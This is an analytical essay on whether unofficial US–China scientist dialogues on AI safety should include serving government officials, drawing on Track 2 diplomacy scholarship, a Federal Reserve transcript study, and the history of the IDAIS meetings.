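# Whether scientist dialogues on AI safety should include serving government officials

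## Unofficial diplomacy and what counts as an official

Scientists from China and Western countries now meet regularly, outside any negotiation between their governments, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, including how AI systems might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. At some meetings they sign a joint statement. Universities, think tanks and small non-profit groups organise these dialogues. The organiser, or convenor, chooses the participants and sets the agenda and the rules on who may repeat what.

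Convenors of scientist dialogues on AI safety must decide whether to invite only professors and researchers from AI laboratories or to add a few people who work for the governments that would have to act on whatever the scientists agree. An official's presence may make the scientists more careful about what they say, but the official may also be the only person there who can take an idea back to a ministry. Scholars of unofficial diplomacy call the underlying problem the autonomy dilemma, in which closeness to government gives a dialogue influence but reduces its independence. Weighing influence against independence requires some agreement on what makes a meeting unofficial and who is an official, and convenors do not fully agree on either.

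### Track 1, Track 2 and the space between

Diplomats sort talks by "track". Track 1 means official talks between governments, whose delegates speak for their states. The United States and China held one such meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, with support from the technology agencies, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States.

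Track 2, also written Track II, means unofficial talks. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat then serving in the State Department, and William Davidson, a psychiatrist, introduced the term in a 1981 article in *Foreign Policy*, about four decades before the AI dialogues began. They argued that official negotiators have to plan for the worst an adversary might do, whereas private contacts are free to look for something better.

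*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief on what Chinese and American experts can safely discuss, uses a textbook definition of Track 2: informal, non-governmental contacts between private citizens or groups of them. A footnote describes Track 1.5 as also unofficial but involving some government officials. Guest and Williams expect much of their advice to apply to both.

The "private citizens" who take part in unofficial diplomacy include people who ran ministries until recently. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, lists former government officials among the typical participants in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In *From Geneva* (2026), the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that runs a long-standing dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security, similarly describes the participants as former officials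 and experts with no government affiliation.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for convenors, covers only dialogues whose participants are not *official representatives* of their governments. A scientist who is employed by a ministry but speaks only for herself would count as unofficial under this definition but not under the Brookings one, so the same meeting could be Track 2 for one convenor and Track 1.5 for another.

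Track 1.5 is looser still, because the label doesn't specify how many officials attend or from which side. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026), an August report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a meeting with AI on its agenda. Chinese government departments and local governments sent representatives. The only American organisation the report names is the Asia Society, a private body, so one could fairly describe the meeting as one between the Chinese state and some American private citizens.

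It is least confusing to use "Track 1.5" for unofficial dialogues in which at least one serving official takes part, in any capacity, and "Track 2" for those with none. Not all convenors follow this usage, so an attendance list, where one exists, is a better guide than the label to whether officials took part.

### How many dialogues there are

In September 2026, ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, described an informal network of US–China expert dialogues spread across think tanks and universities. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, has tried to count such dialogues. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, draws on a database of Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries. Concordia found eight since 2022 that focused on AI, only two of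 which dealt mainly with the safety and governance of the most advanced systems. By comparison, it estimated that there were 40 or more unofficial dialogues on all subjects between the United States and China alone. Concordia seems to count each series rather than each meeting, since it treats one series that had already met twice as one dialogue.

Most participants in these dialogues were specialists in foreign policy or military affairs, and Concordia noted a shortage of academic scientists and people from industry.

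Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Concordia counts 12 "Track IIs" on AI safety between China and the West. This count can't be compared directly with the eight from a little over two years earlier, which covered every AI topic and included Track 1.5. Kimmel doesn't state the newer count's period or criteria, or say whether it includes meetings with officials present. Concordia released a new edition of its report on July 14, 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and the 12 may come from that edition. If all 12 are safety dialogues in the same sense as the earlier two, growth was much more than the 50% that a rise from eight to 12 would imply, but it could be less than 50% if Kimmel used "AI safety" loosely.

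The series have quite different purposes. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series for senior scientists, had held five sessions in Britain, China and Italy when China Focus published *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Brookings and Tsinghua have produced a glossary of each side's definitions of AI terms in national security, last updated in January 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, opened a forum on AI and biology in April 2024. Others cover AI alongside other topics. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) reports on the eighth round of a series that also covers semiconductors.

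### Personal capacity and the Chatham House Rule

Two conventions allow people with government connections to attend. Under the first, a participant speaks in a *personal capacity*, which means their words do not commit their employer or government. Guest and colleagues point out that someone in a Track 2 dialogue can have close professional contacts in government and still speak on these terms. Participants who do so still have the same knowledge and report to the same people after the dialogue.

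Participants in unofficial diplomacy can still argue from a national point of view. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to China in spring 2026 to discuss the loss of human control over AI. They write that they went as researchers and policy practitioners, not as government representatives, and that they "made the American case" on the subject.

Unofficial participants' independence from their government varies by country. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than their American counterparts, because the Chinese government probably has more political influence over universities and companies. They expect this difference to limit what Chinese participants can say and to affect how others interpret it, but they don't conclude that convenors should exclude Chinese participants. A similar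 difference existed at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, where Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs.

The second convention is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it in 1927. Participants may use what they hear, but may not reveal who said it, what organisation the speaker belongs to, or who else was there. Brookings applied the Rule to a July 2026 AI dialogue, for which it wrote the briefing guide *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). An official bound by the Rule can tell the ministry that a Chinese proposal on testing found support, but not whose proposal it was. In a group of twenty people who know each other's work, a colleague at the ministry might well guess whose it was. The only penalty for breaking the Rule is the prospect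 of not being invited again.

Convenors differ in how much they disclose about a dialogue. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese partner kept their 2025 talks off the record but published an agreed text and the names of both delegations. Guest and colleagues see arguments for and against publishing names. Secrecy makes it easier for some people to attend and speak freely, but it can also make the dialogue less credible to outsiders, so they suggest that a convenor might announce only some of the participants. A partial list makes it harder to learn later whether officials made a difference, because officials are the people one would expect it to leave out, and a meeting that passes for Track 2 may not have been Track 2.

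### The ways an official can take part

Officials can have contact with a dialogue at several points, and most of the interesting arrangements fall between fully including and fully excluding them.

A briefing keeps officials furthest from the dialogue. After the participants finish their work, one of them visits a ministry to explain it. The official has heard none of the discussion and can't change the result. A convenor can involve officials more closely by inviting them as guests to a later session, once the scientists have settled their text, as IDAIS has done. The guests can ask questions, and the scientists learn which of their proposals make a government uneasy.

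An observer sits through the discussion without speaking. The step from attending only the later session to observing is probably the largest on the scale, because an observer hears the ideas that the group considered and dropped, and sees who proposed them. A scientist worried about how a remark will sound in the capital would find a silent official hardly more reassuring than one who speaks. Unlike observers, members can tell the group what their ministry has already tried, or which proposal would conflict with a law that the scientists have never heard of.

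Officials can also affect the text of a dialogue's statement. An official who helps draft it can soften a sentence or have it removed. Signing the statement lends it weight, but it is also when the claim that an official is acting in a personal capacity is hardest to maintain, because readers will see a ministry's name next to the signature whatever the disclaimer says about affiliations.

People don't always take on these roles in order. They can sign a statement without having attended the meeting, or leave before the drafting starts. A convenor could include officials in two days of discussion and write the statement after they have gone. Another could exclude officials from the meeting but send the draft to their ministries for comment. The second meeting would look more independent, but its statement would be less so. To protect candor, a convenor therefore has to control who hears the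 discussion, but preventing a diluted statement requires control over who edits it.

### Who is a serving official

A serving official is someone who currently holds a post in a government, a ruling party organ or a state agency. The definition has to include party organs because they help make policy in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, for example, which regulates chatbots, is also the office of a Communist Party commission.

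An executive of such a regulator is the clearest case. According to Concordia AI's review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* (2025), companies must give the cyberspace authorities access to a public chatbot before release, and both the provincial and the national authority must approve it. A laboratory scientist talking to that executive is therefore talking to someone who can delay a product from the scientist's employer, and a declaration of personal capacity does not remove that power.

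A retired vice-minister usually does not count as an official. Convenors treat former officials as ordinary Track 2 participants, and many seek them out for their contacts. Convenors need only check that the retirement was complete, since a former minister may still hold a seat in a party body.

A scientist who advises a ministry isn't a serving official, though an adviser can have more influence than many officials. In March 2024 a Chinese law professor led a group of experts who published their own draft of a national AI law. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, the legislature's legal affairs commission, the cyberspace regulator and two ministries later attended a meeting where the draft was discussed. The professor held no post in any of these bodies. Governments also nominate experts to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review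 with its secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute. These nominees have a government's confidence but may not have a government job, so "adviser" seems the right word unless the government gives them instructions.

The head of an institute affiliated with a ministry is much harder to classify. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) produces much of China's published research on AI governance. Concordia AI accurately describes it both as a "non-state public institution" under the industry ministry and as a government-backed think tank. Former CAICT leaders have gone on to government posts. Guest and colleagues call the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which builds advanced models, a "quasi-government organization". It receives money from the central government and the city.

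A convenor who excludes officials, and counts anyone with state funding as one, loses a large share of the Chinese scientists who know the subject. Counting only people with civil-service contracts would admit, as independent experts, some who carry out a ministry's work every day. Individuals also move between official and unofficial roles within a week. The director of the Shanghai AI Lab chairs a national standards group whose vice-chairs, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, include staff of CAICT and of a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The vice-chair from the ministry's institute would be hard to describe as a private citizen. For the others, a workable test is whether a ministry can tell them what to say at the meeting, though a convenor abroad will often be unable to find out.

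Whether a professor who runs a national AI safety institute counts as an official depends on the country. Britain's institute is part of a government department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department, so whoever runs either of them is an official. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese experts set it up themselves, as indicated by the title of a study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. An academic who heads it need not hold a government post, but still meets foreign institutes as China's closest equivalent to their directors. A convenor who applied the definition strictly would exclude the British director and admit the Chinese one, which is hard to defend as equal treatment.

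The status of staff at intergovernmental bodies is disputable for another reason. Staff of the International Telecommunication Union hold public posts but serve no single state, so they fall outside the definition. This reasoning is less convincing for someone on loan from a national ministry who expects to return there. It fails for European Commission staff, who enforce the European Union's AI law and are in practice regulators.

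Even a guest who is clearly an official may be the wrong one to invite. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in governing advanced AI, from CAISI to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for diplomacy with China. China has a similar range of ministries and agencies. In both countries, the people who know how to test a model often lack the authority to make decisions. A convenor with room for only one official may have to choose between someone who can follow the scientists' argument and someone with the authority to act on it.

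## The arguments for keeping officials out and for letting them in

People who disagree about whether to invite officials rely on four claims. Three support keeping officials out: scientists speak more freely without them, statements drafted without them go further, and officials bring hedging and state vetting. The fourth, which supports letting them in, is that an official who attended will carry ideas into policy better than one who was only briefed. A convenor could consistently accept all four.

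### The autonomy dilemma

Herman Kraft, a political scientist from the Philippines, described the underlying problem in a 2000 article on the "autonomy dilemma" of Track 2. Ball and Kwa (2010) reprinted the article in *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region*. Kraft studied ASEAN-ISIS, a network of policy institutes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a nominally non-governmental body founded in 1993 that officials attend in a private capacity.

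Closeness to government gave both bodies influence. From 1993 the institutes met ASEAN's foreign ministers every year, and their recommendation helped create the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments discuss security. But Kraft argued that the same closeness weakened their ability to think critically. Officials' attendance was only one cause. Some of the newer member institutes were government agencies, and governments funded Track 2 work as long as it supported their policies. A convenor can therefore lose its independence through its funding, even if no officials attend.

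Kraft also looked at what he called Track 3, groups made up largely of activists that kept their distance from governments. They criticised governments openly and produced some of the most original ideas about security, but lacked an audience able and willing to act on them. By 2009, when Kraft wrote a postscript, the Regional Forum's working groups were using CSCAP's reports and CSCAP wanted still closer involvement. He concluded that Track 2 might have to live with the dilemma.

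His cases concern whole organisations and their ties to government over many years. The convenor of an AI dialogue has a narrower decision to make, about who attends a meeting lasting a few days, and can have close ties to a ministry without inviting anyone from it.

### Whether people speak more freely without officials

The argument that keeping officials out makes participants more candid holds only if three things are true. Participants must have something to say that they would rather their government did not hear. They must face some harm if the government does hear it. And keeping officials out must actually prevent the government from hearing it.

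The first two are easy to believe of, say, a researcher at a Chinese company whose next chatbot needs a regulator's approval. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule because it makes it easier to speak freely, and they note that the organisers of Pugwash, whose history they draw on most, thought confidentiality essential.

The third is much shakier. Ministries can ask participants what happened when they return home, so a scientist who worries about her government also has to worry about what her compatriots will report. The effect of an official's presence on what she says is roughly the increase in the chance that her government hears it, multiplied by the harm to her if it does. For many Chinese participants, the harm may be large but the increase small, because they already assume that their government will learn what they said. For many Americans, the harm is probably small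 but the increase large. In both cases, keeping the official out may increase candor less than it seems to.

A convenor could test the claim that scientists speak more freely without officials by running some sessions with officials and some without, with the same scientists and similar topics. A note-taker would count the questions, disagreements and departures from national positions in each session. If the counts were similar, that would be evidence against the claim. Asking participants whether they *felt* freer would provide weaker evidence, because most of them expect to feel that way.

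### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best measurement of how an audience changes expert deliberation comes from central banking. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied the Federal Open Market Committee, the 19 people who discuss and set American interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts of everything they had said had been kept. The Federal Reserve quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts once they were five years old, and later extended the policy to new ones. The transcripts therefore show how the same people talked before and after they knew that outsiders would read their words.

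Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, for the 19 members serving at the time. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and measured what each member talked about with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words into themes. They analyzed each meeting's round on the state of the economy, for which members prepare, separately from the more spontaneous debate on what to do about interest rates.

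In the interest-rate debate, members argued back and forth less after the change and gave longer speeches. They made about 16% fewer statements and asked about 29% fewer questions, but spoke about 30% more words and cited about 45% more numbers.

These averages are not conclusive, because other things changed after 1993. The economy was different, and the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed some short interjections. The main test therefore compares newcomers with veterans. Newcomers still have a reputation to make, so an audience should affect them more. The equation is

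$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \eta E_{it} + \phi\,(T_t \times E_{it}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is some measure of how member $i$ spoke at meeting $t$, such as the number of questions. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs that member's usual habits, and $\delta_t$ absorbs anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession. $E_{it}$ is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve system, $T_t$ is 1 after the change and 0 before it, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The interesting number is $\phi$, which measures how much the effect of experience shifted once members knew about the transcripts.

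After the change, newcomers cut their statements in the interest-rate debate by about a third of the earlier average, and their questions by about half, relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience. They also became slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan. In the prepared round, however, they cited many more figures and covered a wider range of topics. These effects almost entirely disappeared when Hansen and colleagues reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, as they should if the real change caused them.

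Surprisingly, newcomers gained influence. Their colleagues, including Greenspan, became more likely to take up topics that newcomers raised. The effect on Greenspan from one meeting to the next was between about 2% and 12%, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity, though they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

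Calomiris (2020) is less positive about the same committee, describing members who settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The governors, who work in Washington alongside the chairman, cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four after 1993. Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the governors and got stronger results, so private bargaining in Washington probably doesn't explain what they found. But no analysis of transcripts can detect arguments that took place in private. A convenor who includes officials might likewise find that the sessions go well but the frank conversations happen outside them.

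The analogy with AI dialogues is loose. The committee's members were public officials, and their new audience was the public five years later, whereas a scientist at a dialogue would face an official the same day. The members mostly risked their reputations, while a scientist might risk funding or permission to travel. The size of the effect therefore doesn't carry over, but its direction plausibly does. An audience suppresses spontaneous exchange, especially among junior people, but it also makes people prepare more carefully, a benefit that those who argue for excluding officials tend to leave out.

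A dialogue may be able to get the benefits of both keeping officials out and letting them in. At the Bank of England, the committee that sets interest rates debates freely on the first day of its meeting and reads out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. A convenor could similarly keep officials out of the open discussion and invite them to hear prepared presentations afterwards.

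### Whether texts drafted without officials go further

In 1997 some members of ASEAN-ISIS drafted a statement criticising Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia, which was about to join ASEAN. Other members objected that the statement violated the principle of non-interference, and the network never issued it. Kraft uses this case to illustrate what can happen when government agencies belong to a Track 2 network.

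The general argument for keeping officials out is that scientists would sign some sentences that an official could not, and an official with any say over the text will get those sentences softened or removed. Excluding officials would preserve the sentences only if nothing else restrained the scientists, which is doubtful. In a study of CSCAP that Ball and Kwa also reprint, Sheldon Simon found that Track 2 specialists tend to limit their ideas to what they think governments will accept. Officials took part in CSCAP, so his finding doesn't show whether the specialists held back because officials were present or because they wanted governments to listen. Still, a scientist who hopes to brief a ministry next month has a reason to soften her own sentences even if no official takes part.

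Another problem for the argument is that a convenor who wants a bold statement may both exclude officials and invite scientists who are already alarmed about AI. The boldness could then come entirely from the choice of scientists. Comparing statements from different groups can't settle this, so it would be better to compare drafts of the same statement from before and after officials commented on it. If the same scientists signed equally specific red lines with officials editing the text, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

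A bolder statement may also be worth less to the scientists who wrote it, because a ministry that had no part in it can praise it and do nothing. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues for scientist-led meetings because talks led by states cannot escape politics and scientists are more comfortable than political leaders with admitting uncertainty. But it also warns that policymakers can co-opt independent expertise, reframe it or blame it.

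How much a convenor loses when officials block a text depends on the intended readers. The Cambodia statement reached some ASEAN foreign ministers even though the public never saw it. If the aim was to tell ministers what their own experts thought, it partly succeeded. Blocking publication would defeat a different purpose that Guest and colleagues see for a text on AI, which is to let people in each country know that experts in the other are worried too. Knowing this might make people less afraid that the other country won't match their precautions.

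### Whether officials carry ideas into policy better than briefings do

Scholars of peace talks use the word "transfer" for the way ideas move from unofficial meetings into government decisions. In the Clingendael Institute's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, Dalia Dassa Kaye prefers "transmission" for the last stage, when ideas become policies. She treats transmission as one of three roles for a dialogue. The other two are socialisation, in which participants get used to dealing with one another, and filtering, in which they come to treat other people's ideas as their own.

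The case for including an official is that the same person can hear why the group rejected the obvious alternatives, come to regard the surviving proposal as partly hers, and return to an office where she can act on it. An official who only gets a briefing learns the conclusion without the argument, and she can't tell a colleague how, for example, the Chinese participants reacted to a proposal for joint testing.

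For this to work, the official must hold a relevant post and her superiors must be willing to listen. Their willingness may matter more than her attendance. Cuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four unofficial initiatives between Israelis and Palestinians, on water and on Jerusalem. The initiatives influenced the process of the official negotiations more than the outcome. She found one case in which an initiative affected the outcome. Its organisers had carried out their transmission strategy effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will.

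The initiatives that Çuhadar studied worked mainly through influential people. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) found that Israeli–Palestinian initiatives during the peace process favoured elite and professional participants. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, looked for participants who were politically influential but held no office. Such people can explore an idea without committing anyone, and they still have access to decision-makers. If a convenor can find participants like this on both sides, a serving official adds much less.

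People without office have passed ideas from unofficial dialogues to governments before. Lieberfeld (2002), in *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa*, found that unofficial meetings between white South Africans and the African National Congress contributed directly to the government's decisions about negotiating. A CSCAP working group developed a definition of preventive diplomacy that the ASEAN Regional Forum adopted in 2001, but it is hard to know whether this was because officials took part in CSCAP or because CSCAP's leaders attended the Forum's own meetings. In 2007 Indonesian officials suggested holding the two bodies' technical meetings back to back, which would give officials regular contact with the experts without including them in the experts' discussions.

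All this evidence comes from regions where governments were already negotiating or about to start. *Transfer 2.0* (Çuhadar and Paffenholz, 2020) extended the theory beyond workshops, but only to other ways of taking part in peace negotiations. The United States and China have had only occasional official talks on AI. An influential professor may therefore have no negotiator to call, which would make an official who understands the subject harder to replace. This seems to be the best reason to think officials matter more in AI dialogues than the older cases suggest.

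The claim would be wrong if proposals from meetings without officials, followed by good briefings, turned up in policy as often as similar proposals from meetings that officials attended. This is difficult to check, and *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz, 2023), a study of Yemen and Syria, has an appendix on the methodological problems of tracking transmission. Governments are also more likely to send someone when they already care about the topic, so meetings with officials would look effective even if attendance did nothing. The evidence would be more convincing if an official could point to a particular decision and explain what she had understood from the discussion that a summary would have missed.

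Inviting officials from only one side might do harm. In the cases Cuhadar studied, people and ideas moved unevenly from the unofficial meetings into the negotiations, and this was a barrier to success. A Track 1.5 dialogue with Chinese officials but no American ones starts with that imbalance.

### Whether officials bring hedging and state vetting

Officials hedge when they speak. Kraft reports a common view that their "private capacity" is a "polite fiction". An official who expects others to treat her words as her government's will stick to positions it has already announced. The other participants then respond to those positions, and the meeting starts to resemble a negotiation in which nobody has the authority to agree to anything.

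Vetting concerns who attends and what they may discuss. Guest and colleagues expect that the organisers of an intergovernmental meeting could choose which government or ministry to invite, but that the invited government would choose whom to send. A ministry probably also chooses the attendee when the convenor of an unofficial dialogue asks it for "someone who works on AI".

In CSCAP, a government's conditions restricted both what members could discuss and who could attend. Its founders wanted to engage China and thought a Track 2 forum would be a safe place to talk about Taiwan. China agreed to join only if the members never discussed Taiwan and Taiwan had no committee of its own, and the members accepted. In 2009 China's representatives set terms on which Taiwanese scholars could attend the general conference, including a list of approved names. Kraft saw this as progress toward including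 Taiwan, but also as evidence that the autonomy dilemma remained.

But China obtained these concessions as a condition of joining a supposedly non-governmental body. It didn't need an official in the room to object when somebody mentioned Taiwan. A government can put similar pressure on a meeting of professors through their employers or by controlling their permission to travel. Excluding officials therefore does more to prevent hedging, which depends on who is speaking, than to prevent vetting, because the professors may still need permission to take part.

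Even an official's hedging can be useful. Scientists can learn something about a proposal if the official says nothing about it after repeating the standard line on nine others.

The claim about hedging would be weaker if officials regularly suggested options that their governments had not adopted. The claim about vetting would be wrong if governments made the same demands about guests and topics whether or not the convenor had invited an official.

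### The 2023 guide for convenors

The most detailed advice on running these dialogues is in a guide that Guest and colleagues published in October 2023 through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They drew on earlier meetings about dangerous technologies, handbooks on Track 2, and their own experience of AI governance, but they describe their experience of safety dialogues in particular as limited.

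The proposed meeting would consist mainly of people with a technical background, who would search for the truth together rather than negotiate. The facilitator should ask open-ended questions, restate a participant's view before responding to it, and point out agreements before exploring disagreements. The agenda should include technical problems, partly because they more often have right answers and partly because people who have worked on one together may find it easier to talk about policy afterwards.

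Much of this comes from Peter Jones's 2015 handbook, *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*. Jones recommends "problem-solving workshops", in which participants analyse a dispute together instead of repeating their positions. When a large group gets stuck, he suggests handing the question to a small group with something in common. His example is a group of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose shared experience might give them a better basis for trust than the full delegations had.

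Guest and colleagues expect most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions afterwards. They therefore want participants who are well connected to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence but willing to look beyond official positions, which is close to Kelman's formula. They also want participants to understand how little influence some of the others have. Otherwise, trust may suffer when a participant's laboratory does the opposite of what the participant said it should.

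They say a convenor may keep participants' names from the public, but they think hiding them from governments is neither possible nor desirable. Governments would know about the meeting and who is going, but would not take part. Public hostility can make a government keep its distance even when officials know who attended. They cite President Lyndon Johnson's administration, which avoided Pugwash because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges.

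None of this shows that excluding officials works better. Guest and colleagues chose to write about dialogues without official representatives and then asked how to run them well, so a convenor can't use their guide as evidence against inviting officials. They say that other kinds of dialogue could help too, and in a footnote they suggest that somebody look for best practices from Track 1.5, adding that the literature on it seems thinner than the literature on Track 2. The Track 2 handbooks are mostly about resolving violent conflicts, often between groups within a country.

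Fynn Heide, one of the guide's three authors, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. Similarities between the guide and IDAIS's practice are therefore not independent support for either.

### Leaks and private foreign policy

One concern some critics have about the dialogues, whoever attends, is that participants will give away sensitive technical information. Guest and Williams distinguish between *proliferation*, which spreads knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, and *unintended capabilities disclosure*, which reveals how advanced a country's systems are when its government would rather keep that secret.

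Proliferation is hard to rule out because some safety methods also make AI more useful. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. Disclosure can happen by accident, when someone mentions which research areas a company is investing in, or on purpose, when a participant shares a secret to build trust. A rival could then target a weakness it had not known about, or act more boldly because it knew more about what it was facing.

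Guest and colleagues think the additional risk of spreading technical insights is small. A researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it, and one who doesn't will be especially careful in front of a rival. This argument is persuasive about methods but less persuasive about disclosing a laboratory's progress, because a laboratory that is further ahead than anyone realises would not publish that fact. Guest and Williams recommend topics that carry little risk of either kind, such as red lines, how to govern safety tests, and how to detect unusual behaviour in a system. Guest and colleagues add that a convenor could leave out researchers who work directly on making models more capable.

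An official could make leaks either less likely or more harmful, depending on which government they serve. An official from the speaker's own government may know what that government wants to keep secret and can steer the conversation away from it. Security agencies would worry more about an official from the other government than about any other listener.

The other concern is that private citizens are conducting foreign policy without permission. Guest and colleagues warn that government officials may see a dialogue this way, and that the backlash could reduce the influence of the participants or of people working on AI safety generally. They advise facilitators to make clear that everyone represents only themselves, and to keep the discussion on AI rather than wider relations between the countries. They also suggest inviting people from other countries and people with varied views of the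 rival power, so that the meeting doesn't look like a gathering of its sympathisers.

This objection gives a convenor some reason to let officials in. If an American official attends, the US government cannot easily complain later that it knew nothing. But her presence makes it harder to claim that nobody spoke for the United States, and the Chinese participants may report a private remark as a signal from the US government. Telling the relevant ministries about the meeting in advance would give the scientists much of the same protection without putting an official in the room.

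## IDAIS: scientists draft, then officials hear the result

At three of IDAIS's five meetings, scientists first agreed on a statement, and policymakers then joined them to hear it. Whether the two stages are separate depends on who sits with the scientists while they draft, and a few of the signatories would be hard to call independent of a government.

### Organisers and funding

Four scientists convened the first meeting, in October 2023. Two work in China. Andrew Yao is at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The other two are Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have won the Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Because the convenors come from both sides, neither delegation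 attends as the other's guest.

FAR.AI, an American non-profit research group, did the practical work. According to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, its partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the event and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The forum began as a project under FAR.AI's legal umbrella and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

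The Safe AI Forum receives no funding from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own history of the series. Company staff still take part. Executives of the Chinese companies Zhipu and ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, and a researcher at the American company Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. The assurance also doesn't cover government funding, which was part of Kraft's worry about Track 2 in Southeast Asia.

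### Oxford, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The organisers date it October 31, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but don't say how long it lasted. The participants wrote a joint statement with recommendations for governments and AI developers.

One of the meeting's stated aims was to inform talks between governments, but the organisers mention no session with policymakers. CHAI published the full statement in a press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, which governments could read like anyone else.

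### Beijing, March 2024

The scientists met at a hotel in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. The Safe AI Forum's partner this time was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the "quasi-government" laboratory mentioned earlier.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the participants spent the first day comparing their research agendas and discussing possible systems of regulation, and had agreed on a statement by the end of it. The statement proposed red lines for AI, such as a ban on systems that can replicate autonomously or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. On the second day, the participants presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company chief executives and discussed existential risks from AI with them. The announcement names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder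 of the AI company 01.AI, but none of the officials.

The officials could question the text, praise it or object to it, but about two dozen people had already accepted it. A scientist who wanted a stricter red line than her government would like could argue for it on the first day without an official listening. The drawback, as is usual with a briefing, was that the officials learned which red lines the group had chosen but not necessarily which ones it had rejected.

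This sequence doesn't guarantee that the text was free of official influence. The scientists presumably knew on the first day whom they would meet on the second, which gave them a reason to soften the text. Somebody probably also arrived with a draft, since one day is very little time to write a detailed statement, and that draft could have circulated before the meeting. The text could also have changed afterwards. According to the Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*, the group issued its statement in the days after the meeting, when the officials had already given their reactions.

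None of this is evidence that anyone changed the text to please a government. But a convenor could easily rule that out by publishing the statement before the officials arrive or by giving a dated copy to a third party.

The Financial Times wrote that the meeting "included officials from the Chinese government" and took this as a sign of tacit official endorsement. Meaghan Tobin, reporting for the New York Times that September, wrote instead that the group had briefed senior officials on its discussion. The organisers' timetable fits Tobin's account better. Briefing officials afterwards may well suit a government, since they can show approval by attending without having to answer for any particular sentence.

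### Venice, September 2024

According to the organisers' history, the third meeting ran from September 5 to 8, 2024, with three days of sessions. The Safe AI Forum held it with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, in a building owned by the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen. Participants discussed how to enforce the red lines drawn in Beijing.

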